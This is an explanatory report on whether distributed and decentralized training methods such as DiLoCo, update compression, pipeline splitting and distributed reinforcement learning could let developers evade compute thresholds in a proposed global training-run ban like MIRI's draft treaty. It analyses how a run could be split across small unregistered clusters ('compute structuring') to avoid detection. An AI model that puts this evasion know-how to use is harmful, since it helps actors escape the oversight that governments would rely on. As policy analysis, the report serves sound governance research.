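# Decentralized and sub-threshold training as a way around a global training-run ban

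## What a training-run ban limits and two ways around it

A training-run ban forbids anyone to train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Its supporters fear that AI systems far more capable than people could escape human control, and they want governments to stop developers from building such systems until someone knows how to do it safely. They propose a global ban because one developer anywhere could defeat that purpose. To enforce it, inspectors would mainly look for large groups of AI chips and check what the owners do with them. The most detailed proposal is a draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in California, published in November 2025.

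The plan assumes that dangerous training needs a large number of chips in one place. According to *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a study of whether Europe could jointly use its scattered computing power, this was true for the most advanced models until recently. Methods for training one model across separate sites have since improved. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) warns that developers who dislike regulation could arrange their hardware to escape registration and monitoring.

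### Training and how to measure it

The models behind chatbots are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means searching for good values for these parameters. The network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a short word or a piece of a longer one). The training program compares the prediction with the real text and works out which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error. This set of changes is called the gradient. The program applies the changes and repeats the process over trillions of tokens. Developers call this long first phase pre-training. The next phase, post-training, is usually shorter. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the program strengthens whatever led to good results.

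All of this consists of multiplications and additions. One such arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. For the usual kind of language model a simple estimate works well:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards through the network to find the gradient takes about four more. A model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens would take a hundred times as much, or 6 × 10^24. The estimate leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, and for models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, only that fraction counts. But the developer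 chooses the number of parameters and tokens before training starts, and so can report the size of a run in advance.

### Why regulators watch computing power

A developer needs data, algorithms and computing power (compute) to train a model. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, so a government will struggle to keep them from anyone. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that this makes compute an unusually good point of control. Authorities can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, and very few companies can produce the chips. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML knows how to build.

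Compute also tracks what regulators care about, since models' general performance improves predictably as developers use more of it. MIRI's drafters would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so they settled for compute as a stand-in. It is imperfect because, as Sastry and colleagues point out, some specialized systems do impressive things with little compute, and better algorithms lower the amount that any given ability requires. A legal definition can also fail to cover models built with new methods. According to Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasoned at length before answering, would probably have fallen outside SB 1047, a vetoed California bill written for the next generation of frontier models.

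Large clusters are easy to find because they use so much power and land. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest runs of that time well above 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households, and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* notes that a multi-gigawatt data centre is straightforward to track when it covers half the area of Manhattan.

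Smaller clusters are harder to detect. The MIRI drafters consider sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide (one H100-equivalent is the speed of one H100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip). They think intelligence services could probably locate sites of around 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000, and below 100 they expect detection to be quite difficult. These thresholds are judgments rather than measurements, but it is hard to dispute that difficulty rises as sites shrink. Both ways around a ban depend on using the smallest sites.

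### The limits in the MIRI draft

The draft is written for a coalition that the United States and China would lead jointly and other countries would join later. MIRI's *Summary* gives the main provisions in plain language. Three of them limit the size of training runs, and a fourth limits how much unregistered hardware anyone may hold.

Anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without permission. Larger runs are monitored, and the developer must report them in advance, with all the code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the coalition's technical body can order a pause if the model starts to show worrying abilities. The drafters chose 10^22 because models trained with that much compute have so far looked harmless and because hobbyists are unlikely to reach it by accident.

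The draft prohibits all training above 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The drafters wanted a limit below the level at which they expect danger from current algorithms, with some margin for better ones. By MIRI's count, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4, so the ban would hold new models to a tenth or less of the compute that leading companies were using.

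A separate limit prohibits post-training existing models with more than 10^23 FLOP. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of their developers had released the parameters for anyone to download. A treaty cannot recall those copies, but it can try to limit how much people improve them.

The draft also sets a cluster limit, because inspectors cannot tell from outside a building how many FLOP a training run uses. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be registered within 120 days, and its owner must keep it in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Three standard servers with eight H100s each, in the same building, would exceed the limit. The limit is measured in H100-equivalents, so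 it takes fewer chips to reach it if they are faster.

The number 16 comes from a calculation about time. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format and twice as many in a coarser 8-bit format. The drafters assume the faster format, and they assume that the chips achieve half of their peak speed, which they regard as realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then perform

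16 × 1,978 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second.

At that speed, 10^22 FLOP takes 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP takes two years. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore reach the level where monitoring begins, but reaching the level of the ban would be impractical. The table applies the same arithmetic to the other figures.

| Training FLOP | What the figure marks | Time on 16 H100s |
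|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitoring begins | 7.3 days |
| 10^23 | Limit on post-training of existing models | About 10 weeks |
| 10^24 | Limit on all training | About 2 years |
| 10^25 | Size that about 30 models had passed by 2025 | About 20 years |

As the second row shows, the owner of a single unregistered cluster could break the post-training limit in only ten weeks, without any workaround. The slowness of training protects the ban only against new models, and it protects more as models get larger.

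None of these figures is settled. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the same text, describes its numbers as best guesses that need further study, and notes that 16 H100s is twice the amount that the accompanying book presents as clearly safe. The later draft allows for lowering the limit to 8 if 16 proves too generous, though smaller clusters would be harder to find. Other proposals set different thresholds with milder consequences. A bill that Anthropic reportedly drafted, and that circulated in Congress in October 2026, would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems subject to special rules, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

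### No such ban is in force

As of early December 2026, the MIRI draft remains a proposal, and no global limit on training exists. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the Chinese government's version says only "AI Dialogue". According to both official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of military decisions that involve AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen,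 2026) noted that neither side has explained how this will work.

Neither agreement restricts training. MIRI does not expect governments to adopt its draft in one step. Its suggested path includes communication channels between senior officials early on and negotiations over verifiable limits on training later. There is no sign yet that those negotiations have started.

The proposal in Congress closest to a ban is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill is unlikely to pass. The bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do, such as exceed human cognitive ability, so it is unclear how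 an inspector would recognize a forbidden training run before it ended.

Three other bills have a more conventional design. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the evaluation of advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to a training-run ban. It would let a federal agency require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the inputs to developing frontier models. Compute is one of those inputs, so the clause might one day lead to a limit on training, but it would bind only companies under American law. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according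 to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Two ways around the limits

Under a ban like MIRI's, a single hidden cluster of 16 H100s would be too slow to train a large model, and a bigger one would be easier to find.

One way around the ban is to spread a single training run over many small clusters. Each cluster, or node, stays under the cluster limit at its own site, and the nodes exchange their results over the internet so that they all train the same model. If the exchange took no time and lost nothing, a hundred nodes of 16 H100s would finish in about a week what one node does in two years. Real networks are less efficient because internet connections are far slower than the cables inside a data centre. A good part of the disagreement about the ban depends on the technical question of how much less efficient they are.

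The other way is to do many training runs, each below the limit, and combine the results. A developer might chain the runs, starting each from the model that the last one produced, or train several models separately and merge them. A hundred runs of 10^22 FLOP contain as much arithmetic as one run of 10^24, but they may not produce as good a model. Whether the runs are legal depends on how the rules add up compute across connected runs.

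A developer could try to get around the cluster limit by spreading a run across sites, around the training limit by cutting it into separate runs, or around both by combining the two methods. Kryś and colleagues call dividing a job to avoid oversight "compute structuring." The term echoes banking law, where structuring means breaking up a deposit so that each part stays below the amount a bank must report. In their example, a malicious actor splits a training run into smaller workloads and has different cloud companies run them at the same time. Each company would see only an ordinary customer, so detection would be difficult unless the companies shared information.

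Kryś and colleagues also distinguish distributed training from decentralized training, which policy debates often confuse. They define distributed training as a run that one organization coordinates across physically distant sites. Large companies already do this openly, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and Google with Gemini 1.5, each trained across several data centres. In decentralized training, independent participants contribute the hardware and no central body is in charge. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the startup Prime Intellect and its contributors trained on several continents over ordinary internet connections. No project was fully decentralized when they wrote, although some had stated that as their goal.

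Writers use "decentralized" in different ways. Hyperdimensional, for instance, applies it to a single developer with several data centres. The simplest convention is to call any training run across separate sites "distributed", whoever controls the sites, and to call it "decentralized" only when many independent participants supply the chips.

The difference matters for enforcement. A secret programme run by a company or a state would be distributed but not decentralized. It would have one owner who could be made to stop, so its success would depend on nobody finding that owner. A volunteer network can hardly stay secret, because it has to recruit. But if its participants coordinate directly with one another and the network carries on when some of them leave, the authorities may know all about the run and still have no single person or place through which to end it. Kryś and colleagues call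 this problem the erosion of "shutdownability".

### Forbidden, but hard to enforce

The MIRI draft's definition of a cluster covers chips in different places. Chips count as one cluster if they are at the same site, if the connections between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if their owners have "networked [them] to perform workloads together". The last condition has no minimum speed or maximum distance, so a hundred nodes on three continents that train one model are a single cluster of 1,600 H100s, 100 times the limit. Owners may keep smaller groups of chips unregistered only if they do not link them into a larger cluster, move them between sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. Governments may not break up a large cluster to keep it off the register.

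MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that distributed training "was already forbidden", but "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable." An evader could secretly collect thousands of chips in nodes that each fall below the reporting limit. If inspectors found one node, they would see a collection of chips that anyone may lawfully own, and the owner could deny doing anything wrong. The node is illegal because it is connected to the others, and the inspectors would have to prove that connection.

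The drafters chose 25 gigabits per second because it is slower than the links between AI servers but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre, so ordinary people would never break the rule by accident. They also assumed that training over slower connections would be impractical. Newer training methods weaken that assumption, and in 2026 MIRI amended the definition to limit a cluster's memory as well as its connection speed.

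Arms control offers a precedent for a narrower ban. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because the parties could not reliably detect underground tests. The MIRI draft instead bans all distributed training above the limits, even at scales where its authors concede that detection is difficult. Supporters and critics can therefore agree on what the draft prohibits but disagree on whether violators would be caught.

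## How one model can be trained on many small clusters

Training a large model means dividing the work among many chips. In the most common arrangement, data-parallel training, every node holds a full copy of the model. At each step, the nodes take different pieces of a batch of text, and each computes a gradient from its own piece. They then average their gradients over the network, and each node applies the average to its copy, so the copies stay identical. The result is as good as if one computer had processed the whole batch.

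This works well inside a data centre and badly anywhere else, because at every step each node has to send and receive a gradient, which contains about one number for every parameter in the model. Rahman puts the standard connection in a modern data centre at 400 gigabits per second or more. Home internet connections typically upload at about 60 megabits per second (Mbps), more than 6,000 times slower, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review of the field by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

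Epoch AI worked out what that would mean for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Its training took 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million, or roughly 235,000 steps. Suppose that the nodes exchange gradients as 32-bit numbers, once in each direction. Each step then takes

2 × 671 × 10^9 × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10^6 bits per second) ≈ 8 days,

and the whole run takes about 5,000 years. A developer who wanted to keep each exchange under ten minutes at that speed could train nothing larger than 600 million parameters.

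Besides slow connections, a run has to cope with lost nodes. No step can finish until every gradient has arrived, so one missing node stops the whole run. This happens even in the best data centres. Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). Meta could restart from a saved copy each time, but computers connected over the internet may drop out every few minutes, and a run that restarted after each loss would hardly advance.

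### Letting each node train alone

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a way to communicate far less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each node train by itself for hundreds of steps before it contacts the others. The name stands for "distributed low-communication", and most later methods build on it. One round works like this:

1. Every node starts from the same copy of the model.
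2. Each node trains its copy on its own data for a fixed number of ordinary steps, without contacting the others. These are the inner steps.
3. Each node works out how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round.
4. The nodes send these changes over the network and average them.
5. The program uses the average to update the shared model. This is the outer step.
6. Every node takes the new shared model as its starting point, and the next round begins.

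In symbols, let θ be the shared model at the start of a round and θ_i the copy on node i after its inner steps. With k nodes, the average change is

Δ = [(θ − θ_1) + (θ − θ_2) + … + (θ − θ_k)] ÷ k.

DiLoCo treats Δ as a gradient and applies it to θ with momentum, so part of the movement from earlier rounds carries over into the new one. Subtracting Δ from θ directly would give the plain average of all the copies, which performed poorly in the researchers' tests.

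The number of inner steps per round determines how often the nodes communicate. With one inner step per round, DiLoCo is close to data-parallel training. If the nodes communicate only once, at the end, it amounts to training separate models and merging them. The two ways around a ban are therefore extremes of the same procedure.

The main test used a small model with 150 million parameters. After 24,000 steps of ordinary training, eight nodes trained it for 128 rounds of 500 inner steps. The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that the model's prediction leaves open, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02. Data-parallel training with the same compute reached 15.30, although its nodes exchanged gradients 500 times as often. A single node that took eight times as many steps reached 14.72, but it needed eight times as long. Increasing the number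 of inner steps from 50 to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

DeepSeek-V3 is more than 4,000 times larger than that model, so the result proved little about the runs a ban would target. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) tested how the method performs as models grow. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters on one, two, four and eight nodes, with 30 inner steps per round, and tuned the settings separately for each combination. They compared the loss, the standard measure of prediction error, with that of data-parallel training on the same amount of text. With eight nodes, the loss was 3.9% higher for the smallest model and 1.1% higher for the largest.

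That trend would make a ban harder to enforce, because it means distributed training suits large models better than small ones. But there is little evidence at the model sizes that matter for a ban. Charles and colleagues also trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, using settings predicted from the smaller models. On two nodes, DiLoCo slightly beat data-parallel training at both sizes. On four nodes, the penalty was 0.18% at 4 billion parameters and 0.29% at 10 billion, about the same as at 2.4 billion, so the penalty had stopped shrinking. They did not try eight nodes at these sizes.

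Communicating less often is also not enough by itself. Charles and colleagues simulated the connection speed that a 405-billion-parameter model would need to keep its chips computing half the time. Data-parallel training needed 126.5 gigabits per second, while DiLoCo with 100 inner steps needed 2 gigabits per second, about 60 times less but still 20 times the speed of a 100 Mbps connection. The simulation assumed clusters fast enough to finish a step in 26 seconds. Small nodes compute more slowly and so can tolerate slower connections, but they still need to send smaller messages.

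### Sending smaller updates

The two standard ways to compress an update are quantization and sparsification. Quantization stores each number with fewer bits, for example 4 or 8 instead of 32. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Both make the update less accurate, and a parameter that needs a small change in the same direction every round might never receive it.

Error feedback solves this problem. Each node records what it did not send and adds most of it to the next update before compressing again. Small changes accumulate until they are large enough to send, so compression delays most of the information without losing it.

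The most extreme use of these methods so far is in a model that the company Covenant AI trained with outside participants, described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). Each node divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so a block needs 896 bits, 146 times fewer than the 131,072 needed to send every value at 32 bits. The node keeps 95% of the unsent remainder and adds it to the next round. Because nodes communicate only once every 30 inner steps, each one uploads more than 4,000 times less data than if it sent a full 32-bit gradient at every step.

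The effect is easiest to see in a worked example. A model with 72 billion parameters, sent as 16-bit numbers over a 100 Mbps connection, takes

72 × 10^9 × 16 bits ÷ (100 × 10^6 bits per second) = 11,520 seconds,

or about 3.2 hours per exchange. If the program compresses the update 150-fold, the same exchange takes 77 seconds. Covenant's compression is a little weaker than this comparison suggests, because its 146-fold figure starts from 32-bit numbers. Against 16-bit numbers the reduction is about 73-fold, and sending one update at 100 Mbps takes about 160 seconds. For a node that trains for 20 minutes between exchanges, as Covenant's did, either delay is tolerable.

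### Training without waiting

In the original DiLoCo, every node stops computing while the updates travel. The nodes also send their whole updates at once, so they need a fast connection briefly and leave it idle the rest of the time. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) spreads out the traffic by dividing the model into fragments that the nodes exchange at different times. Each node continues to train while a fragment is in transit and applies the update a few steps later. According to Epoch AI, these changes, combined with sending the updates as 4-bit numbers, reduce the required connection speed about 100-fold compared with data-parallel training.

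Streaming still requires all the nodes to advance at the same pace, so a slow or broken node holds up the others. Google researchers removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Each node trains at its own speed and sends fragments to a central program, which keeps the shared model. Once a minimum number of nodes have sent a fragment (just one, in most of the experiments), the program waits briefly for others and then updates the fragment with whatever has arrived. It gives more weight to nodes that have processed more text. A node that fails can rejoin later by copying the current state from another node.

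The team tested this by simulating failures, assuming that each chip breaks down once a year on average. In a system of 1.2 million chips, that means more than two failures a minute. Data-parallel training did useful work only 58% of the time, even in a version that carries on with fewer chips after a failure, compared with 88% for Decoupled DiLoCo with eight nodes. The team also trained real models with 5 billion parameters under these conditions, and the two methods produced models with almost the same scores on language tests, 69.7 for data-parallel training and 69.8 for Decoupled DiLoCo.

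In another experiment, the nodes used two generations of Google's chips, and the slowest nodes trailed the fastest by 18%. The researchers added another 10% of random variation. When the central program waited for all eight nodes, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. With the grace period, they were never idle, and the model was just as good. The method can also use extra hardware for part of a run. When the number of nodes rose from 4 to 16 at intervals, training finished in 62% of the normal time, with no loss of quality.

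The study shows that nodes do not need to match or stay online throughout, which would help someone who has to use whatever chips are available. But the largest model actually trained in the study had 9 billion parameters, and the 1.2 million chips were simulated. The nodes also communicated over Google's data-centre network, so the study does not test whether the same system would work over home connections.

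### Splitting the model's layers

All versions of DiLoCo require each node to hold the entire model, along with its gradient and other working data, so the node's accelerator memory (the fast memory attached to AI chips) limits the model's size. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of this memory. In Rahman's scenarios, a node of that size trains a model with 91 billion parameters, using about 14 bytes of memory per parameter. Two such nodes that share one copy of the model can train one with 180 billion parameters.

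Several nodes can share one copy of a model because a neural network consists of layers, each of which processes the output of the one before. In pipeline parallelism, each node holds a few consecutive layers, so no node needs enough memory for the entire model. Each node runs its layers on the previous node's output and passes the result on. When the text has gone through all the layers, the nodes pass the gradient back in reverse order.

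The drawback of pipeline training is that the nodes have to communicate for every piece of text and cannot wait hundreds of steps between messages. Communication takes up a smaller share of the time as models grow, because doubling the width of every layer doubles the size of the intermediate results the nodes exchange but quadruples the amount of computation. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) makes the same point in reviewing earlier work. Pluralis Research, a company that builds decentralized training systems, has added a method that compresses the intermediate results up to 100-fold.

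Avraham and colleagues describe a public run in which Pluralis used this approach in 2026. The model, Pluralis-8B, has 8.6 billion parameters split into seven groups of layers and was trained on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. The public contributed 330 nodes, most of them consumer graphics cards connected over the internet. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. For each unit of computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s would have, and the finished model was nearly as good as one from a centralized reference run. In tests with 1 billion parameters, training still worked when nodes differed tenfold in speed, and got worse only when fewer than about 85% of the nodes took part in the averaging.

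The run had 330 contributors, but Pluralis controlled who could take part. Its server admitted each node, assigned it a group of layers and issued it a temporary credential. Pluralis could remove a participant by refusing to renew the credential. The run was also small, using about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP by the formula of six operations per parameter per token. That is only slightly above the level at which monitoring would begin under the MIRI draft.

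### The largest runs over the internet

INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's 10-billion-parameter model, was an early demonstration of DiLoCo over real internet connections. Up to 14 nodes took part, each with eight H100s, which is half the computing power that the MIRI draft allows without registration. Each node took 100 inner steps per round and used 8-bit updates. According to Lidin and colleagues, the nodes computed for about 38 minutes and then communicated for 8.3 minutes, so the chips were busy 82% of the time.

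INTELLECT-1 processed 1 trillion tokens in training, which took 6 × 10^22 FLOP in total. Its performance was mediocre. It scored 32.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 41.7% for Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, which had about 40% more training compute. Epoch AI rates it more favorably, as level with a small Qwen model that Alibaba released around the same time and trained with similar compute.

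Covenant-72B is seven times as large, with 72 billion parameters. Training it on 1.1 trillion tokens took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of the MIRI training limit. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and participants earned rewards through a cryptocurrency network. Because some might cheat, a program tested whether each update improved the model and selected at most 20 updates per round. On average, 16.9 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run.

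The organizers expected each participant to have at least eight B200s, a newer and faster NVIDIA chip. According to Rahman's hardware tables, eight B200s have the computing power of about 18 H100s, and 1,536 gigabytes of memory compared with 1,280 for 16 H100s. Each participant would therefore have slightly exceeded the MIRI cluster limit, whereas a node with seven chips would have stayed below it. Nobody has shown a run of this size on nodes that comply with the limit, but these nodes exceeded it by too little for that to offer much reassurance.

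| Run | Model | Training text | Training FLOP | Nodes | Typical node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion parameters | 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 | 8 H100s |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion parameters | 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 per round | 8 B200s |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion parameters | 500 billion tokens | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 contributed in all | A consumer graphics card |

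Lidin and colleagues report that each round had 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. The 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the connection speeds they state, 110 Mbps up and 500 Mbps down. At those speeds, a participant would need about 145 seconds to upload one update and about ten minutes to download the other 19. Perhaps the real connections were faster. But even at the stated speeds, the chips would have been busy about 60% of the time, which is inefficient but workable.

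The finished model compares well with centralized models of similar size. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B and 65.5% for K2, a 65-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project, both of which were trained on more text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6%, below their 84.3% and 82.9%. These results are good evidence that the method works at 72 billion parameters, but weaker evidence that it doesn't make the model worse, because the models learned from different data. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and better training text since then could have hidden a sizable loss in performance caused by the method.

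Other attempts have gone less well. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that Nous Research has been training over the internet, scored 24.2% on MMLU after 1.2 trillion tokens, according to the same comparison, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. Covenant had difficulties too. Fewer participants joined than its organizers had planned for, so they had to extend the training schedule, and late in the run progress stalled until they made the outer steps smaller.

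Rahman identified Covenant-72B as the largest published run based on DiLoCo as of May 2026. Pluralis-8B, released in July, used about a twentieth as much compute, and no run over the internet larger than Covenant-72B appears to have been published by early December. The largest demonstrated run is therefore still below 10^24 FLOP, and any claim about runs above that limit relies on extrapolation. The method might work above the limit even if volunteer networks never grow large enough to demonstrate it.

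### How much compute is lost

Besides leaving chips idle, distributed training may produce a worse model from the same number of operations. A useful measure for comparing runs is effective compute, the FLOP that a single well-connected cluster would need to produce an equally good model.

The main loss of efficiency comes from the number of nodes. During the inner steps, the copies of the model drift apart because each learns from different text. Rahman compares this to walkers who go down into two parallel valleys with a hill between them. The average of their positions may be on top of the hill. With more copies, the differences grow, and the average makes less progress than the individual nodes did.

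Epoch AI concludes from experiments by Charles and colleagues that going from one node to eight is equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. It extends this to 10,000 nodes by assuming that each further eightfold increase has the same effect. Going from one node to 10,000 takes about 4.4 eightfold increases, which is equivalent to dividing the compute by about 6 (1.5^4.4). On this estimate, a run on 10,000 nodes would need about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to match a centralized run of 10^24 FLOP.

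The figure of 1.5 is an average over very different cases. Charles and colleagues measured the loss at eight nodes, and their curve for ordinary training converts that loss into compute. Using eight nodes was equivalent to dividing the compute by about 2.2 for the model with 35 million parameters, but by only about 1.25 for the one with 2.4 billion. If that trend continued, a very large model trained on eight nodes would lose almost none of its effective compute.

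The figure for 10,000 nodes is much less certain, since Charles and colleagues never used more than eight. Douillard and colleagues went up to 64 with their 150-million-parameter model, but going from 8 nodes to 64 took eight times the compute and lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. This is probably partly because the model was too small to benefit from so much extra text. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that thousands of nodes would lose compute as slowly as Epoch's rule implies.

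Rahman's simulator, which he built to estimate what an evader could achieve, is more pessimistic about large numbers of nodes. It multiplies several separate losses:

- Infrequent communication costs 2–10% of the compute in the runs he models.
- Compressing the updates 150-fold costs about 1%, an estimate based on Covenant-72B.
- Drift between the copies leaves between 90% and 15% of the compute, depending mainly on the number of nodes and the size of the model.
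- Splitting layers across nodes adds a further loss, because the program also has to compress the intermediate results.

In one of his scenarios, 34 nodes keep 37% of their compute after these losses, compared with about 50% under Epoch's rule. In another, 625 nodes keep 15%, compared with 28%. He fitted the simulator to experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters, so its estimates are also extrapolations.

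Limited memory causes a separate loss, because small nodes cannot hold the larger model that a developer with a lot of compute would normally train. The developer has to use the extra compute to train a small model on more text, which brings diminishing returns. In Rahman's scenario for 10^25 FLOP, a 160-billion-parameter model processes seven times the ideal amount of text, which removes another 37% of the effective compute. He considers this penalty too harsh when the excess is moderate, since developers often choose smaller models because they are cheaper to run.

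In principle, more chips or more time can make up for all these losses. The losses make distributed training expensive but not impossible, and the cost of a secret run depends heavily on which estimate is right.

### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

Reinforcement learning needs much less communication than the pre-training described so far. The chips spend most of their time generating the model's attempts at problems, which a program then scores. Nodes don't need to exchange gradients while generating attempts. A node needs a copy of the model and a set of problems, and it sends back only text. A 10,000-token attempt takes up a few tens of kilobytes, compared with about 2 gigabytes for one of Covenant's compressed updates.

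The nodes need new versions of the model as it improves. With 32 billion parameters at 16 bits each, one version takes about 85 minutes to download at 100 Mbps. But Epoch AI notes that the nodes can use a version that is two to five steps out of date, so they can keep generating text while the next one downloads. They also need less memory, since they only run the model and do not store gradients.

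Prime Intellect demonstrated this in 2025 with INTELLECT-2. More than 800 nodes generated attempts for QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters, and a separate group of nodes used them to update it. The system discarded sets of attempts whose scores were all equal, because they gave no indication of what to change. This further increased the share of compute that went to generating attempts, which used four times as much as the updates.

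This makes the MIRI draft's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training harder to enforce. A developer who starts from a public model can skip pre-training, the phase that is hardest to distribute. The developers still prefer a single cluster when they can get one. Prime Intellect, for example, trained the successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

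## The view that hidden small clusters can defeat the ban

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a limit on training works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models trained below the limit are harmless. Some researchers think a ban would fail because distributed training is removing the need for such clusters. Rahman, who works at MIRI, the organization that drafted the ban, has made the most detailed case. He calculates that a developer with two unregistered nodes could exceed the 10^24 limit for $1.6 million, and that larger networks of such nodes could exceed every compute threshold enacted or proposed so far.

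### Earlier warnings

Dean Ball made an early version of the argument in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in autumn 2024, soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047. He already thought compute thresholds would work less well over time. Computing gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold comes to cover startups as well as large companies. If the government raises the threshold to spare the startups, it misses small models that have caught up with older large ones. Ball put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, and eighteen months after its release, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on important benchmarks.

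Distributed training adds another problem, because people can use a published threshold to work out how to stay under it. Ball's example was a proposed rule that data centres verify the identity of any customer who uses enough compute to train a large model. A customer could avoid this by splitting the run into "perhaps as few as 3 or 4" pieces and keeping each facility's share below the threshold.

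Ball did not claim that this would work. In 2024 nobody knew how many sites could share a run, how far apart they could be, or whether different types of chips could work together. He expected progress because almost everyone in the field stood to gain from it. Large companies could spread out their demand for electricity, universities could pool the few hundred chips each owns, and Chinese developers could make better use of the chips they could still get under American export controls. Experiments since then have mostly gone the way he expected. He also predicted that attempts to control AI would resemble the "War on Drugs" and drive much of its development out of sight. That prediction is a guess about how developers would behave, and Ball was writing about American regulation, not a treaty enforced by two superpowers.

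In 2025, Kryś and colleagues listed four risks of distributed training: it could enable compute structuring, remove shutdownability, make large runs harder to detect, and help more people build capable models. They expected the last effect to matter especially if the companies that now publish their models stop doing so. But they did not think distributed training made compute less important, because a developer still needs as many chips and only gains more freedom in where to put them. They therefore expected export controls to keep their value and the companies with the most chips to stay ahead. They were unsure how likely anyone was to try compute structuring, and they did not calculate what a network of small nodes could achieve.

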